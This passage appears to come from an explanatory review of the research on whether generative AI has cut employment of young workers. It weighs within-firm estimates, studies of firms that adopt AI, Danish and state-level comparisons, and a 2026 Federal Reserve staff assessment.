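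The 7 percent is not necessarily the true effect of AI, because the test can also remove effects that AI caused. Suppose a call center company loses a fifth of its business because its customers switch to chatbots, and it cuts its young phone agents and its young cleaners by a fifth each. AI caused all of those job losses, but the regression would find no gap because both groups shrank equally.

The test can also fail to remove effects that AI did not cause. If a bank stopped hiring young analysts because it found them hard to train remotely, but kept hiring young security guards, the difference would be included in the exposure gap. The within-firm estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of AI.

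The within-firm estimates also changed the most when the researchers improved the data. One likely reason is that this method can use only companies that employ young people in both more and less exposed jobs, and many of these companies have very few young workers in the least exposed quintile.

An insurance company might have 40 young workers in the most exposed jobs and only two in the least exposed, a cleaner and a mover. If a better conversion table moves the mover's job to another quintile, the company loses half its comparison group. Adding or removing one mover makes no difference to the totals for the whole sample. The simple comparison is therefore more stable, but that doesn't make it a better measure of AI's effect.

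### Studies that identify which firms use AI

A more direct approach is to find out which companies use AI and check whether they hire fewer young people. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) do this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an AI adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator," someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work.

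They then compare changes in junior and senior employment at adopters and at other firms. In a made-up example, junior employment falls by 8 percent at adopters and 1 percent at other firms, a difference of 7 points. Senior employment grows by 3 percent at adopters and 2 percent at other firms, whereas it should be shrinking at adopters if they were just companies in trouble. The change in junior employment at adopters is therefore 8 points worse than we would expect from the other three groups.

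The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), which hosted a seminar on the study, reports that junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell sharply relative to other firms from the first quarter of 2023. Senior employment did not show the same change. The decline is concentrated in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and employers have increasingly removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. The change in advertisements is especially useful evidence because higher interest rates would give employers no obvious reason to make it.

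But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may differ from the rest in other ways. They may have hired too many juniors in 2021, or have managers who were already looking for ways to run smaller teams. The timing objection to the Canaries result also applies to a decline that began in early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Defining adoption as advertising for an AI specialist misses companies that just buy their staff a subscription.

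According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States. However, they found no relationship between changes in a firm's employment and whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. If young workers do equally badly at firms that promote AI and firms that don't, AI is less likely to be the reason.

This is probably the most important evidence against the AI explanation, but it leaves some room for doubt. Many people use chatbots without encouragement from their employer, so the two groups of firms may differ less in actual use than in policy. AI could also affect companies that don't use it, for example if they lose customers to competitors that do. Comparing firms would miss this effect.

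Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of US states by Claude usage fits the AI explanation better. In the states with the most usage, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile has fallen by about 19 percent since November 2022. The decline is smallest in the states with the least usage. But states with many Claude users probably also have many technology companies, so the comparison may partly reflect how that industry has fared.

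Young workers' employment has tended to fall most in occupations where people use Claude for automation, which also supports the AI explanation. Higher interest rates, remote work or poor schooling would not obviously produce that pattern. But this is a comparison between occupations, and automated tasks may be concentrated in routine office jobs that employers were already cutting.

### The Federal Reserve staff's assessment

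*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, describes AI's effects on the labor market so far as "small and somewhat mixed." The economists, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, see evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. The paper gives their own views, not the Board's official position.

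Their conclusion is compatible with a large gap in the Canaries sample, because early-career workers are too small a group to affect total employment much. Carollo and colleagues also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to AI already in use. Some employers may have stopped hiring beginners because they expect to need fewer of them soon, but that motive wouldn't appear in payroll records or data on AI use.
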